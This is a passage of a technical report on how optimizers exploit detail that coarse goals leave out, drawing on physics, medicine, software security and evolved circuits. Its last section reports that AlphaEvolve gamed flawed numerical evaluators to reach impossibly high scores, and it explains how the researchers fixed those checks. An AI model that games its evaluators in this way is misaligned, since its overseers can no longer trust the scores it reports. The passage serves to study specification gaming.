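Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a measure of how far a result departs from chance. It starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and the probability of each outcome without optimization. The measure adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that total. If the total is one in a million, the result counts as log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

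For a goal stated over macrostates, it helps to split the bits into two parts. Let P(s) be the ordinary probability of the desired macrostate s, and P(E | s) the share of its realizations that belong to some exotic kind E. Then

−log2 P(s and E) = −log2 P(s) − log2 P(E | s).

Yudkowsky's measure, applied to U, includes only the first term on the right. If one heating schedule in eight gives the right average, the even room and the split room both count as 3 bits. The second term measures the extra selection needed to reach E. That selection has to come from the tie-breaker or from the way the optimizer builds its solution.

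Suppose one realization in 1,000 (about 2^-10) is exotic, and the tie-breaker ranks every exotic realization above every ordinary one. If a search draws N realizations at random and keeps the best, it returns an exotic one with probability 1 − 0.999^N, the chance that at least one of the N is exotic. That probability is 0.1% for one draw, 64% for 1,024 (2^10) draws, and 98% for 4,096 (2^12) draws. In general, picking the best of 2^n random candidates can reach realizations whose conditional probability is around 2^-n.

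The tie-breaker need not favour exotic realizations as a class. Suppose they cost the same as ordinary ones on average but vary more. Let both sets of costs follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary realizations and 3 for exotic ones, and let one in 1,000 still be exotic. Looking only at the cheapest realizations changes the proportions:

| Saving compared with the average cost | Realizations that save at least this much | Share of these that are exotic |
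|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1 in 660 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 in 8,100 | 74% |
| 5 | 1 in 21,000 | 99% |

Testing a search over a few dozen candidates gives little warning of what a search over a hundred thousand will return, because the best candidate is almost certainly ordinary in the smaller search and exotic in the larger one.

Random selection can't reach the rarest realizations. The chance that 100 gas molecules are all in the left half of their box is 2^-100, which makes that configuration a 100-bit realization. A search that tried a billion arrangements a second would take about 4×10^13 years to try 2^100 of them. Four cubic centimetres of air contain about 10^20 molecules, so the same configuration of that air is a 10^20-bit realization.

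A piston can confine the air to half the box without any search. Slowly compressing N molecules of air to half their volume at a constant 20 °C takes N·k·T·ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For 10²⁰ molecules, that is about 0.28 joules, roughly the work of lifting an apple 30 centimetres. The temperature hasn't changed, so the air still fits the description "this box contains air at 20 °C". The work leaves as heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by as much as the air's entropy fell. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the same exchange for a single bit, where forcing a switch of unknown position to 1 means moving one bit of entropy elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about.

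Bits of improbability are therefore a poor guide to effort. Commenters under the post objected that the measure ignores how many trials an optimizer makes, and *How to measure optimisation power* likewise asks what "a million random tries" is supposed to mean. The piston example supports these objections. The number of bits limits an optimizer that can only sample and select, but not one that can construct its solution.

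### Spin echoes

Anyone who measures the density of a gas squeezed into half a box can tell that its configuration is unusual. Some other prepared configurations match ordinary ones in the macroscopic quantity that people measure but behave differently later. Physicists have produced such configurations since Hahn (1950) reported experiments on liquids such as glycerine in *Spin Echoes*.

Hydrogen nuclei act as tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, slightly more of them line up with the field than against it. A short radio pulse tips the resulting magnetization through 90°. The magnetization then rotates around the field, about 30 million times a second in Hahn's apparatus, and induces a signal in a coil. The field is slightly uneven, so nuclei in different places rotate at slightly different rates. They fan out until they point in all directions, so their contributions cancel and the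 signal dies away. The experimenter applies a second pulse at a time τ after the first, and at time 2τ the signal returns as an echo.

*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains the echo for a second pulse of 180°. (In the case that Hahn illustrates, both pulses are of 90° and the realignment is only partial.) The 180° pulse flips the plane in which the nuclei rotate, so that those that had run ahead are now behind by the same amount. They keep their speeds, and they catch up. Let nucleus i rotate at a rate ω_i, starting from angle 0. At time τ its angle is ω_i·τ. The pulse changes this to −ω_i·τ, and after another interval τ the angle is

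−ω_i·τ + ω_i·τ = 0,

whatever ω_i is.

In *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, Lavis (2004) simulated 500 such magnets rotating at random rates between 0.75 and 1.25 radians per unit of time. He tracked the magnetization along the starting direction, (1/N) Σ cos θ_i, which is 1 when all the magnets point that way. It fell quickly and then fluctuated around 0. He applied the reflection at time 100, and at time 200 the magnetization was back to 1.

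If 500 magnets instead have random angles at time 100, independent of their rates, their magnetization is also close to 0, usually within a few hundredths. The same pulse and wait leave them as scattered as before. An echo would occur by chance only if each magnet's angle matched its rate. If a match within 10° either way is good enough, the probability is (1/18)^500, or about 10^-628. Specifying the angles that closely takes about 2,085 bits, yet two radio pulses are enough to prepare this state of near-zero magnetization and turn it into an echo.

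The order survives as a correlation between each nucleus's direction and the strength of the field at its position. *Information in statistical physics* points out that the experimenter can restore the order without measuring these correlations, as long as they know how the sample got into its state.

The theorem from *Poincaré Meets Bellman* does not apply here, because its condition on transitions has to hold under every available action. If the experimenter waits, the prepared sample and the random one both stay near zero for a very long time, but they behave differently under the second pulse.

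Philosophers of physics disagree about what the echo implies for coarse descriptions in general. The *Field Guide* reports that Blatt, and later Ridderbos and Redhead, took it as a reason to reject coarse-graining as a basis for statistical mechanics, because an experimenter can distinguish the sample from one in true equilibrium without measuring any individual nucleus. Lavis and Ainsworth saw only a rare, skilfully engineered state of a kind statistical mechanics has always allowed. *More on the demons of thermodynamics* (Jeener, 2023) adds that Hahn's own explanation implies no violation of the second law.

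Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, takes a middle position. A coarse description predicts well when the detail it discards has no effect on later coarse states. In the echo, the discarded correlations are crucial, so we shouldn't expect the coarse prediction to hold. Robertson says such cases are exceptional because "nature is kind". That is a reason to rely on coarse predictions for states that arise in the ordinary way, but an optimizer's solutions may not arise that way.

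A finer macrostate would remove the surprise. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) argues that the entropy never falls during the experiment if the macrostates include the correlations between spin and position. In this report's terms, the prepared and random samples share a macrostate only if φ records magnetization alone.

### When the result stays ordinary

A weak search rarely finds a strange configuration. A thermostat that can only switch one heater on or off can't split the room into hot and cold parts, and the table above shows how rarely a search through a few dozen candidates returns an exotic one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is consistent with this because it covers only where a sequence of states ends up in the long run, and doesn't give how fast features the goal leaves out decline.

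Fine control can use more energy than it saves. If the curtain motor draws 5 watts and splitting the room saves only 4, the optimizer keeps the temperature even. The piston and the radio pulse need little control because they act on every particle in the same way. An arbitrary arrangement of 10^20 molecules that no short procedure produces would require controlling each molecule separately. The echo also weakens as the gap between pulses grows, because nuclei disturb their neighbours and molecules drift into places where the field is different. Hahn used this decline to measure how fast these processes happen. The unusual configurations an optimizer can reach are mostly those that a simple operation produces and the surroundings do not quickly destroy.

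A tie-breaker can also be unrelated to how exotic a realization is. If a controller picks the schedule whose file name comes first in the alphabet, and the names are unrelated to temperatures, the chance of an exotic realization stays at 1 in 1,000 however many schedules it compares. Some tie-breakers favour typical realizations. If both halves of the room lose heat equally and the cost of running each heater rises with the square of its output, the cheapest plan runs the two heaters equally. Arbital likewise accepts that if no stage of an optimizer's search sought extremes, the only problem would be ambiguous instructions.

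*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that uncertainty has a similar restraining effect, because an optimizer pushes unconstrained variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, and no real optimizer does. In the room example, a controller that has never drawn the curtain might give the split room a 95% chance of holding the average and the even room a 99% chance, and so keep the room even. But in the widget example, uncertainty leads the optimizer to take unusual measures to make the outcome more certain. And if a few trial runs with the curtain raise the split room's estimated chance to 99%, the two plans tie again and the controller goes back to comparing their heating bills.

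## When configurations that count the same differ in what matters

A controller that breaks ties by heating cost does no harm if all the tied rooms are equally comfortable, but it does harm when two rooms meet the goal equally well and differ by the authors' own standard, V. This mismatch can arise in two ways. First, a configuration may clearly realize the macrostate but have different effects from the usual realizations, as with the split room, whose average temperature really is 20 °C. Second, the authors may never have decided what the coarse description means for that configuration. Suppose one air molecule in a thousand carries all the kinetic energy and the rest are still. Averaging the energy over all the molecules gives 20 °C, but a physicist would say that this air has no temperature, because its molecules lack the usual spread of speeds.

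### One cholesterol level, two risks

Total cholesterol is a sum, so changing it means changing at least one of its parts. Spirtes and Scheines work out the consequences in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using an invented example. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and low-density lipoprotein (LDL). In the example, HDL and LDL are each either low or high. High HDL tends to prevent heart disease, and high LDL tends to cause it. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one is high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other.

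| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Multiplying each share by its risk and adding the results gives the rate of heart disease in the whole population:

0.48 · 0.4 + 0.12 · 0.1 + 0.32 · 0.8 + 0.08 · 0.3 = 0.484.

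For people with medium cholesterol, only the two middle rows count:

(0.12 · 0.1 + 0.32 · 0.8) / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61.

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of disease is 0.1 if the treatment makes HDL high and LDL low, but 0.8 if it makes HDL low and LDL high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*, because setting the total does not fix the underlying variables that cause the disease.

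The rate after treatment depends on how patients reach medium. If a fraction q of them reach it through high HDL, the rate is 0.8 − 0.7q. A doctor who prescribes the same drug to everyone makes q either 1 or 0, so the rate is either 0.1 or 0.8, and neither 0.484 nor 0.61 predicts it. The 0.61 figure averages 0.1 and 0.8 in the proportions in which the two kinds of medium patient occur, 27% and 73%, so it would be right only if the treatments reproduced those proportions. If the doctor is told only to reach medium as cheaply as possible, drug prices determine whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.8.

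The doctor could also miss the best option by relying on the observed rates. People with medium cholesterol have heart disease more often than those with low cholesterol (0.4) or high cholesterol (0.3), yet the lowest-risk group in the table has medium cholesterol.

A randomized trial would not expose the ambiguity. A trial of a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL would find a rate of 0.1, and its results would not show that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a rate of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines regard 0.1 on its own as a misleading answer to the question of what medium cholesterol does. They would accept either the whole range of possible effects or "can't tell". They also mention putting prior probabilities on the underlying variables, but this works only if the priors describe how people will carry out the manipulation. Priors based on the general population would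 give 0.61 again.

Observational data can sometimes reveal the problem. In the example, another illness, Disease 1, has a probability of 0.9 in people with high HDL and 0.2 in people with low HDL. Among people with medium cholesterol, those with Disease 1 are therefore more likely to have high HDL. The table's figures imply that 36% of this group have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without Disease 1. If total cholesterol captured everything relevant to the heart, the two percentages would be equal. But this check requires a variable that tracks the hidden difference, and it can compare only realizations that occur in the data, so data from untreated patients can't be used to test an exotic realization that none of them have.

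The ambiguity also depends on which variables the model includes. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that every action manipulates some set of variables, but whether it counts as manipulating a particular set depends on what else is in the model. In a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease, giving a pill counts as setting total cholesterol. Once the model includes HDL and LDL, giving the same pill counts as setting HDL. An agent with the smaller model cannot represent the choice between the two ways of reaching medium total cholesterol.

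### A drug that hit its target while deaths rose

The drug torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as its developers intended, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who didn't. It blocks cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which carries cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol, and a potent blocker also lowers LDL cholesterol. People who have high HDL and low LDL without the drug have less cardiovascular disease.

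*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the main trial, ILLUMINATE. The investigators randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to take either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, or atorvastatin alone. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting torcetrapib. The torcetrapib group had 7,533 patients and the comparison group 7,534, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The investigators planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days, on the advice of its safety board.

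After 12 months, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. By the end of the trial, 6.2% of this group had suffered a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.0% of the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups over time, was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without.

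The patients' cholesterol really had changed. The usual explanation is that torcetrapib also had other effects. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, levels of the salt-regulating hormone aldosterone also rose, and potassium fell. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) use earlier measurements of 1,129 blood proteins in some of the patients. Levels of 200 of these proteins had changed after three months of treatment. They attribute 70 of the changes to altered blood fats and treat the rest as side effects. "High HDL and low LDL" describes both a treated patient and someone who has always had such levels, but the two differ in many other ways.

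Blood pressure alone does not account for the deaths. The American College of Cardiology reports that 0.9% of the patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died, compared with 1.5% of the others. Barter and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown and do not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* raises a different objection to the side-effect explanation. If the changes in LDL and HDL should have cut mortality by 25% and 75%, then side effects must have cancelled both benefits and also caused the harm seen in the trial, which the review puts at 25%. The review adds the three figures and finds a 125% side effect implausible. (The trial's 25% refers to cardiovascular events, not deaths.) This is mainly a reason to doubt that raising HDL helps the heart, because without that benefit a much smaller side effect would explain the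 result.

Trials of other CETP blockers support this doubt about HDL. Armitage and colleagues compare four drugs:

| Drug | Patients in trial | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Patients with major events, drug vs comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | up 72% | down 25% | 6.2% vs 5.0% |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | up about 25% | unchanged | 8.3% vs 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | up 132% | down 37%, or more likely about 19% | 12.9% vs 12.8% |
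| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | doubled | all non-HDL cholesterol down 17 mg/dl | 9% fewer with the drug |

*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) concludes that patients benefit in proportion to the fall in LDL cholesterol and related particles, not the rise in HDL. It also cites genetic studies in which variants that raise only HDL were not associated with cardiovascular disease. Kastelein has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he is chief scientific officer of NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), which is testing a fifth CETP blocker, obicetrapib, in an outcome trial with over 9,500 patients.

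HDL may therefore be a *marker*, a variable that accompanies good health without producing it. If so, no method of raising HDL would help, which is a different problem from the ambiguity in the cholesterol example. Torcetrapib and anacetrapib are closer to that example because both drugs raise HDL and lower LDL, but patients did worse on torcetrapib and better on anacetrapib. The match is inexact because the sizes of the changes, the patients and the lengths of follow-up all differed.

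A trial published in November 2026 had a milder result. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) reports that pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, to 64.4 nmol/L, compared with 233.4 in the placebo group. After a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group had had a major cardiovascular event. Lipoprotein(a) may be only a marker, according to NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026), although cardiologists also suggested that treatment might need to start earlier or last longer. Moving a target by unusual means can thus leave the outcome unchanged. In the torcetrapib trial, the drug itself probably also caused harm.

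### Configurations the description does not cover

A laboratory can measure the cholesterol of a patient on torcetrapib, and nobody disputes what the result means. A computer, by contrast, can enter a state that its designers' description does not include. Dullien formalizes such states in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, as part of a theory of computer security.

Dullien starts with the *intended finite-state machine*, the machine the programmer wants. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, the possible inputs and outputs, and rules that give the next state and the output for each state and input. His example is a machine that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone enters a stored password, the machine returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. An intended state is a set of stored pairs.

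The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes the computer behave like the intended machine. A concrete state of the computer consists of the contents of every memory cell, the program and the line that runs next. Two maps connect the levels:

- The *instantiation map* γ takes each intended state to the set of concrete states that can represent it. If the program keeps its pairs in a list with 5,000 slots, a single pair can occupy any of the slots, so at least 5,000 concrete states represent the same intended state.
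- The *partial abstraction map* α takes a concrete state back to the intended state it represents. "Partial" means that α has no value for some concrete states.

α plays the same role as the coarse-graining map φ, and γ gives the realizations of each intended state. But φ in the room example assigns a macrostate to every microstate, whereas α has gaps. Dullien uses these gaps to divide the concrete states into three groups.

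*Sane states* are those for which α has a value. *Transitory states* have no value under α but occur partway through an intended change, for example when the program has stored a new password but not yet its accompanying secret. From a transitory state, the computer must reach the intended next state before it produces any output, whatever inputs arrive. All other concrete states are *weird states*.

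In every state the designer intended, each stored password has exactly one secret. A memory that holds the same password twice, with two different secrets, is therefore a weird state, and there is no answer to which secret belongs to that password. Programming mistakes, hardware faults and errors in copying a program can all lead to weird states.

When the computer enters a weird state, it keeps running instructions that the programmer wrote for sane states. Dullien calls the resulting device a *weird machine* and explains that it is very hard to determine in advance which states it can reach. We can't predict its behaviour from the intended machine's rules, because they only cover what follows an intended state.

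Similarly, if φ has no value for a configuration x, then U(φ(x)) has no value that the people who wrote the goal intended, but the scoring program will usually return a number anyway. For the air where one molecule in a thousand carries all the energy, averaging still gives 20 °C and so a utility of 1. That configuration is harmless, since collisions would spread the energy among the molecules in well under a microsecond. The danger comes from configurations that last, score well and lie outside what those people meant.

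The two kinds of mismatch need different repairs. Someone who learns that "medium cholesterol" covers two groups of patients can split it into two macrostates and score each one. If the original description never covered a configuration, splitting does not settle what that configuration should count as. Someone has to decide and extend the description, as people must when they ask whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

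Dullien can draw a sharp line between sane and weird states because he assumes an intended machine with a definite set of states. He argues that nobody can define a software flaw without reference to what a correct version would have done. Goals in ordinary language rarely come with a correct version to compare against. One person may regard Yudkowsky's molecular smiling faces as real smiles that do nobody any good, while another may deny that they are smiles. They would agree that the outcome is bad but might disagree about which part of the goal to rewrite.

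### When a coarse goal is safe

Spirtes and Scheines also give a version of the cholesterol example in which the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. The risk is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Both ways of reaching medium lead to a risk of 0.3, the same as the rate observed among people whose cholesterol is already medium. Spirtes and Scheines call the effect on heart disease *determinate*. A doctor can choose the cheaper treatment without changing the risk to the patient's heart.

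The effect on Disease 1 remains ambiguous, because a patient who reaches medium total cholesterol through high HDL has a 0.9 probability of getting the disease, while one who reaches it through high LDL has a 0.2 probability. Total cholesterol is therefore a safe target for someone who cares only about heart disease, but not for someone who also cares about Disease 1.

If the two medium groups had unrelated risks, those risks would almost never be exactly equal. Standard methods of causal inference rule out such coincidences by assuming *causal faithfulness*, which Spirtes and Scheines had to relax to allow for their second example. A biological mechanism that responded only to total cholesterol would make the two risks equal without coincidence.

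Agreement at one moment isn't enough either. Suppose that patients with high HDL and low LDL stay as they are, while each patient with low HDL and high LDL has a 50% chance of developing high HDL as well within a year. In the first year both groups have a heart-disease risk of 0.3. In the second year, the risk for the stable group is again 0.3, but for the other group it is

0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.55.

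A general safety condition has to cover both present value and later change. The theorem in *Poincaré Meets Bellman* provides such a condition if its costs stand for losses of V. Let T(z | x, a) be the probability that action a takes microstate x to microstate z. For any two realizations x and y of the same macrostate, the condition requires that

V(x) = V(y)

and, for every action a and every macrostate t,

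Σ T(z | x, a) = Σ T(z | y, a),

where each sum runs over all the realizations z of t. The two realizations need not lead to the same microstates, as long as each macrostate is equally likely to follow.

For a process without actions, mathematicians call the condition on transitions *lumpability*, because the fine states can be lumped together and the coarse ones still predicted. With actions and values included, the whole condition is a form of *bisimulation*, which de Blanc used in approximate form to translate goals between ontologies. When it holds and a goal scores the macrostates correctly, an optimizer can't exploit differences between microstates within the same macrostate. Refinement invariance guarantees equal values only for U, not for V.

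If V and T are known, a simple procedure finds the coarsest description that meets the condition. It first groups states with equal value. It then separates states in the same group that differ in their chances of moving into some group under some action, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. In the second cholesterol example, without drift over time, a person who cares only about heart disease gets three groups: low, medium and high. If the person also cares about Disease 1, medium splits in two. Every combination of HDL and LDL then has its own group, so the coarsest safe description is the full one.

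The procedure is least useful for exotic realizations because it needs their V-values as input, and the people who set the goal have never considered those realizations. It also has to test every available action, including ones like the second pulse in a spin echo.

### What an approximate match guarantees

Real configurations seldom match exactly, so designers need to know how much performance an agent can lose when they group near matches together. Li, Walsh and Littman set out a framework for exact groupings in 2006. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) extends two of its groupings to states that match only within some tolerance ε. When ε = 0, an agent loses nothing by planning over the groups, a core result of the earlier framework.

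In their setting, an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. (γ is here a discount factor, a number below 1, not Dullien's map.) The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent finds the best plan for the coarse model, then carries it out in the detailed world by taking the same action in every realization of a macrostate. Compared with the best plan that uses all the detail, it loses at most

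2 · ε · η,

where η depends on what the realizations have in common.

One kind of match concerns *optimal action values*. The optimal action value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If realizations of the same macrostate differ in these values by at most ε, then η = 1/(1 − γ)^2. Another kind is an approximate bisimulation, in which the realizations differ by at most ε in their rewards and in their transition probabilities. In that case,

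η = (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)^3,

where n is the number of fine states.

Abel and colleagues note that the bound becomes meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), because no agent can lose more than the largest possible total. Solving for ε shows how close the match has to be before the bound guarantees anything:

| Kind of match | ε must be below, for γ = 0.9 | ε must be below, for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
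| Optimal action values | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Rewards and transitions, 100 fine states | 0.00006 | 0.0000005 |
| Rewards and transitions, 1 million fine states | 0.000000006 | 0.00000000005 |

A room full of air has far more than a million microstates, so the bound for rewards and transitions is useless there. But that bound covers the worst case, so coarse plans for rooms could still work well. Abel and colleagues found in simulations that approximate grouping simplified several tasks with a limited loss in performance. The bound for optimal action values does not grow with the number of states, but calculating those values can require solving the detailed problem first, which grouping states is meant to avoid.

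Abel and colleagues define the reward of a macrostate as a weighted average over its realizations, and their bound holds for any choice of weights. The rate of 0.61 for people with medium cholesterol is such an average, with weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the two medium groups had nearly equal risks, an optimizer could replace the ordinary proportions with its own and barely change the rate. But their risks are 0.1 and 0.8, so the rate can fall anywhere between those values, depending on the weights.

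These bounds concern an agent that ignores the detail below the macrostates. An optimizer that exploits exotic realizations may instead plan with the full detail and use only its goal to score the results. Suppose that at every microstate the goal's score U(φ(x)) differs from V(x) by at most ε. For any plan, the discounted totals of U and V then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Let p be a plan that is best by U and q the plan that is best by V. By the standard V, p scores at most ε/(1 − γ) less than it does by U. By U, p does at least as well as q, and q in turn scores at most ε/(1 − γ) less by U than by V. Hence

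V-total of p ≥ V-total of q − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 100, whichever tie-breaker the optimizer uses. This bound holds without any condition on transitions, because the optimizer tracks the detail itself and the goal scores every later step. If the goal scores only one moment, as a goal for the temperature at noon does, differences in what happens afterwards matter again.

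All these guarantees depend on the largest difference between any two realizations, however exotic. Suppose one in a million rooms with an average temperature of 20 °C is split and worthless, and all the others have a value of 1. Two rooms drawn at random then differ in value by 0.000002 on average, and a designer who inspected a thousand of them would probably find no difference. But the largest difference is still 1, so ε = 1. With γ = 0.99, the formula then allows a loss of up to 200 when the most that can be lost is 100, so it guarantees nothing.

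## Recorded cases of search exploiting detail below the specification

The split room is invented, but engineers, mathematicians and programmers have reported real searches that produced configurations they had not planned for. Some of these results met the stated goal in an unusual way, as the split room does. Others passed the check without meeting the goal, like the cold room whose thermometer sits in a warm box. Judging a case requires knowing what the experimenters specified, what the search could vary, and what they found when they examined the result.

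### A circuit that used more than its logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users configure by loading a string of bits. The bits set what each logic cell computes and which other cells it connects to. Engineers describe the chip digitally, with a 0 or a 1 on every wire. This description is coarse because the voltage on a wire varies continuously and many voltages count as the same digit.

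Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, presented the first case of artificial evolution working directly on an FPGA's configuration. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 1 for one and 0 for the other. The search controlled the 1,800 bits that configured a corner of the chip, according to *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*. A genetic algorithm scored a population of bit strings and bred new strings from the better ones. Thompson tested the candidates on a physical chip rather than in simulation. After about 3,500 rounds, the circuit separated the tones well.

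Thompson supplied no clock, though a human designer would probably have used one. Logic cells switch within nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes a tenth of a millisecond per cycle, and designers usually time such comparatively long intervals by counting clock ticks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Some cells were necessary even though no chain of connections led from them to the working part of the circuit. The digital description can't account for this, because it allows one cell to affect another only through a connection. The influence must pass through something that description omits, such as the shared power supply. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) also notes that parts of the circuit that look unnecessary to a human were essential.

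Thompson's circuit is a true exotic realization because it distinguishes the tones without deceiving the measuring equipment. Whether it is also a failure depends on what the user wanted. Thompson deliberately let evolution explore beyond conventional design methods, and by that standard the experiment succeeded. A manufacturer who planned to load the same 1,800 bits onto thousands of chips might well object. Two chips of the same model share a digital description but differ slightly in their analogue properties, and a score measured on one chip does not reflect whether the circuit works on another. The digital rules poorly predict this circuit's behavior, just as the intended machine's rules poorly predict the behavior of a computer in one of Dullien's weird states.

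### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The search controlled a simple arrangement of transistors, and a repeating signal appeared at the output. When the experimenters looked more closely, they found that the circuit was picking up a signal from nearby electronic equipment instead of generating its own. The news report *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008) compares the circuit's behaviour to that of a radio receiver.

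This is the closest recorded match to the split room. The circuit fully meets the goal "the output repeats", since its output voltage rose and fell repeatedly. But Bird and Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, and this one was a receiver, so its output would stop when somebody switched off the other equipment. People who see a repeating signal at the output of an isolated circuit normally infer a source inside it, which is correct in ordinary engineering.

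The match is imperfect because an engineer could say that the goal was always to build an oscillator and that testing the output was only a way to check for one. In that case, the radio passed because the test was faulty. Whether the radio met the goal depends on how the goal is worded, as with the boxed thermometer.

The configuration that met the goal also included equipment in the room, which the search could not rearrange as it could the transistors. A full list of the ways to satisfy "the output repeats" would therefore have had to account for the circuit's surroundings.

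Even close inspection does not always reveal how a result works. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell found it difficult to explain the evolved circuits that had followed the rules. Nobody can tell whether a circuit meets the goal in an ordinary way without being able to explain how it works.

### Functions that beat an approximate score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches through computer programs. A language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and a user-supplied evaluator runs each new program and scores its output. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

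One of their problems asks how well a function f can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The quantity to maximize is

R(f) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x)·f(x+t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Earlier work had shown that R can reach 0.37 and cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The system always eventually returned a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

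Numerical integration can give the wrong answer for an irregular function. Suppose a program estimates the integral of a function from 0 to 1 by averaging its values at 100 points. If the function equals 1 within a millionth of each point and 0 everywhere else, the program estimates the integral as 1, but the true value is 0.0002.

Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with a fixed step size. This removes the approximation. If the steps have width h and heights a_1, a_2, and so on, the overlap at a shift of k steps is exactly

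h · Σ a_i · a_(i+k).

The overlap changes linearly between two such shifts, so its lowest value is at one of them, provided that a whole number of steps fits into the interval from 0 to 1. A finite list of sums then covers every value of t.

A second exploit arose because the evaluator drew straight lines between correct points. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of dots with some pairs joined. Its edge density is the share of all pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of all triples in which every pair is joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. The evaluator took 100 graphs as input, plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the resulting curve.

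Georgiev and colleagues noticed their mistake because the exact answer to this problem was already known, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the true curve. Between certain densities the true curve bulges upwards, so a straight line passes below it. For example, a large graph with two equal groups of dots, joined only across groups, has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, a straight line between these two points gives a triangle density of 0.133, but the known minimum is 0.142. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

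The fix uses a limit on how fast the curve can rise. As the edge density increases, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises by at most three times as much. At an edge density of 0.6, the two graphs above therefore give only an upper bound of 2/9, or 0.222, on the minimum. This bound is loose but valid, and graphs with densities nearer 0.6 tighten it. With the corrected score, no choice of 100 graphs can produce an area below the true one, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

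Both exploits relied on faults in the checker. The irregular function did not have the overlap that its score indicated, and some points on the straight lines corresponded to no graph. But the mechanism resembles the one in the split room. A vast number of functions share the same values at 100 sample points. For the smooth functions that people usually write down, those values give a good estimate of the integral, but the search returned a function for which they did not. If the goal had been about the sampled values themselves, that function would have been an exotic realization of it.

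### Closing the gap between sample points

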